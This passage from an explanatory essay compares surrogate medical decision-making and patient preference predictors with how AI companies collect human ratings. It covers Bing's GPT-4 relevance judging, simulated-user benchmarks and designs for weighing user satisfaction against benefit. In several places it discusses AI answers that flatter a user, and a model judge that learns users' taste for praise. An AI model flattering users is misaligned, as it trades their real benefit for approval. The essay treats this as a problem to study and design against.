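The Swiss families did share a lean. Averaged across methods, they were right 85% of the time in scenarios where most patients wanted treatment, but only 70% of the time where most patients refused it. The researchers had expected families to overestimate the wish for treatment, so they counted tied votes as a refusal. With that rule the votes were right 71% of the time in their comparison of tie-breaking rules, and with the opposite rule 64%. (They also report that the choice of rule changed the share of votes for treatment from 50% to 81%. Only 17% of votes were tied, which could have changed it by 17 points at most, so at least one of these figures seems to be wrong.)

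The tie-breaking rule reduced the shared error, which pooling could not do, because the rule relied on knowing the error's direction. A company whose raters lean towards validation could do something similar by counting the candid answer as the winner when raters call two answers equally good. If the company had the direction wrong, the rule would add to the error.

### Predicting from what other people want

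Another approach is to predict a patient's wishes from other patients' wishes, without relying on anyone who knows the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues showed that even a crude rule based on what most Americans want can match surrogates' accuracy. Frey and colleagues cite another study in which surrogates were right 74% of the time and a statistical rule 75%.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Rid and Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. Large surveys would record people's age, sex, religion, education, values and experience, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a particular incapacitated patient would most likely choose.

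*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) sets out the common objection that decisions about a patient should rest on that patient's own values, not on a correlation between age and treatment preferences. The objection applies even when the prediction is right. Our novelist might reasonably resent an assistant that praised her chapter because writers her age tend to like praise, even though she wanted it.

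*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) tries to meet this objection by fine-tuning a language model on material by or about the patient. Its opening case is a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state who left no directive. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted, so pooling their views would be of little use to her.

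In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to critics of this idea and acknowledge that they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. Another team, which includes two of those critics, has built a simpler system that predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy. Its developers describe this as on par with or better than typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. But those estimates came from other patients and scenarios, and accuracy varies so much between scenarios that a fair comparison would need relatives and the system to predict the same patients' answers to the same scenarios.

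Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. They compare this with how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. Such a figure implies lower accuracy if it is a share of that consistency than if it is a raw percentage. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that does 85% as well as they do is right about $0.85 \times 0.80 = 68\%$ of the time.

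Some critics object that language models give inconsistent answers, and that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness, can change a prediction. Others worry about privacy, about damage to family relationships, or about a system that can't understand the reasons behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues regard most of these as problems to test and design around. They point out that no one can check a prediction against what an unconscious patient wants, whether it comes from a machine or a spouse. A company can usually check predictions about AI users by asking them.

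Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a system could use its predictions to draft an advance directive while the person is still well, so that the person can correct it. An assistant could similarly tell the novelist that it assumes she wants the main structural problems first, and let her say otherwise.

People's opinions of predictors depend on whether the predictor would replace the family's decision or advise the person making it. In a Swiss study, Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 older people to rank six ways of making a decision for an incapacitated patient. Respondents most wanted a surrogate chosen by the patient, followed by a family decision, and ranked last a statistical rule that would decide in the family's place. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, however, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates moderately or strongly supported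 using a predictor to advise them if it made them more accurate. The paper cites an earlier study in which most patients did too.

The surrogates also wanted to decide how to use the prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities.

### Choosing a judge by its agreement with users

Search companies have long faced the raters' problem, since they pay people to judge whether a web page suits somebody else's query. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft dealt with it for its search engine, Bing. Searchers labeled results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of their own search. Their labels produced about 2.5 million pairs of results, one better and one worse, in about ten languages. Microsoft then looked for the model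 and prompt that best reproduced the searchers' preferences.

The table compares each type of labeler with Bing's typical crowd workers.

| Labeler | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | Baseline | Baseline |
| Best crowd workers, trained and closely supervised | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | +28% | One-twentieth |

These are relative gains. If typical crowd workers had been right 60% of the time, GPT-4 would have been right about 77% of the time and the employees about 74%. Training and supervision improved the human labelers considerably, so outsiders' errors are not all beyond repair. (GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might do better.)

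The searchers' labels also let Bing discover an error that raters shared. Thomas and colleagues give the example of raters who don't recognize that a searcher wants to reach a particular website, and so fail to reward results that lead there.

GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. The researchers tested GPT-4 on a public collection of documents, where the people who wrote the search topics had also judged the results. They paraphrased one prompt 42 times without changing what it asked for, and GPT-4's agreement with those judges (kappa) ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. In an earlier study of documents from the same collection, crowd workers scored between 0.24 and 0.52 and people in a controlled lab scored 0.58, so rewording the prompt could move GPT-4 from below the lab workers to well above them. The researchers couldn't tell from reading the prompts which would do best.

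Picking the best of 42 prompts risks picking one that did well by chance. To check this, Thomas and colleagues repeatedly split the documents into two random halves, chose the best paraphrase on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen paraphrase beat the original prompt in 989 of 1,000 splits.

Companies could choose instructions for human raters in the same way. They could write several versions, give each to different raters, and keep the version whose raters' choices best match those of a few thousand users.

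This method's weakness is that it treats the user's label as correct. That is reasonable when a user wants a bus timetable, but a judge trained on users' labels for feedback on their chapters would also learn any taste they have for flattery, unless the labels recorded their considered preferences.

### Language models in the place of users

Bing's result shows that a model can predict which page a searcher wants more accurately than human outsiders can. It doesn't show that models can predict what people enjoy reading. Wang and colleagues found that judges without information about the user were poor at predicting satisfaction with chatbot answers.

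In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' assumptions about popular answers with readers' votes. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. Then they asked the models to write answers aimed at each level.

Answers that models wrote to get more votes contained more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, popularity was more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was, if anything, slightly less common in popular answers. The researchers also fitted a scoring rule to the answers that each of four model families had written for the different levels, then applied it to real answers. The scores' correlations with real popularity were between −0.10 and −0.04, so the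 qualities that made an answer engaging by the models' standards were practically useless for predicting votes.

This suggests that a model judge might undervalue warmth, the opposite of the error that critics attribute to human raters. But an answer can have emotional appeal without telling someone they are right. Most of the voters also hadn't asked the question, so Zhang and colleagues compared models with another group of outsiders, who can give hundreds of votes to a moving answer that doesn't help the person who asked.

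In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had one language model play users with 44 different personas, such as a retired person on a modest income or a busy manager. For each persona, the model worded a task as that user would, asked an AI agent to do it on a computer, and rated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5.

The simulated users did complain, even though language models tend to be agreeable. When the agent had met every requirement of the original task, the model gave the top rating 62.7% of the time when playing a persona, and 25.9% of its ratings were 3 or lower. When the same model made the request in its original wording, without a persona, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. These ratings don't show whether simulated users are too easily pleased, because real people might have rated the same results lower. Researchers would have to collect real people's ratings of those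 results to find out.

The 44 personas are also not independent judges, because one model's assumptions about people shaped them all. Thomas and colleagues found a related problem when they told GPT-4 to simulate five raters in a single reply. On average, this lowered its agreement with the human judges by 0.13 points of kappa.

On tasks where the agent changed something, such as when it sent an email, Li and colleagues had the persona rate the result twice, first when the agent reported that it had finished and again after seeing what had changed. Rating twice would be useful with real users. For example, a novelist could rate comments on her chapter when she receives them, and again after she has tried to use them.

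### Changing the rating task itself

A company could also change what it asks raters to do. Some evidence supports three designs, but much of it comes from models.

| Design | Evidence from people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters write the prompts they judge | Anthropic and others have used it, but existing datasets don't isolate its effect | Not applicable |
| Raters see the user's goal | Asking a partner directly helped, but written directives didn't help surrogates | A fuller account of the goal improved agreement by 0.06 points of kappa |
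| Raters answer separate questions | Thomas and colleagues say it helped their human judges, without giving figures | Separate questions improved agreement by 0.21 points of kappa |

Raters who write their own prompts don't have to guess what someone else wants, but they may invent needs they don't have. Asking them to bring a real question of their own, as the participants in Chu's study did, should reduce this problem but may also make them more susceptible to flattery.

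Showing raters the user's goal reduces their guesswork while still having them judge as outsiders. The benefit seems to depend on what the description of the goal says. In the document tests, a short restatement of the query improved GPT-4's agreement with the judges by only 0.01, while the fuller account of what would count as a useful document improved it by 0.06. Information about the person may be less useful than information about the request. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the persona's profile, the profile wasn't enough to restore the performance the agent had lost when personas reworded the tasks.

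Nor was requiring the agent to ask a question. Across the study, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. The couples in Eyal's experiment had a list of exactly what to ask, while a company would have to work out which question matters. For the chapter, that question could be as simple as "Are you still revising this?"

The largest improvement in Thomas and colleagues' tests came from having GPT-4 score a page's relevance and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall score. They suspect this helped because the model worked in steps, and that the particular questions mattered less. For AI answers, the obvious questions would be how much the rater likes the answer, how satisfied she thinks the user would be, and how much good it would do the user. The document tests did not show whether raters can judge these three things separately.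 A careful company would ask about the user first or give the questions to different raters to limit projection.

The company could then check predicted satisfaction against users' own ratings. It would also have to decide how much satisfaction should count. Suppose a rater gives the admiring answer 8 out of 10 for the novelist's satisfaction and 4 for benefit, and gives the blunt answer 5 and 8. If satisfaction has weight $\lambda$ and benefit has weight $1-\lambda$, the admiring answer wins when

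$$8\lambda + 4(1-\lambda) > 5\lambda + 8(1-\lambda)$$

which means when $\lambda$ is above $4/7$, or about 57%. A company that asks only which answer is better leaves each rater to choose her own $\lambda$, and the click doesn't record what she chose.
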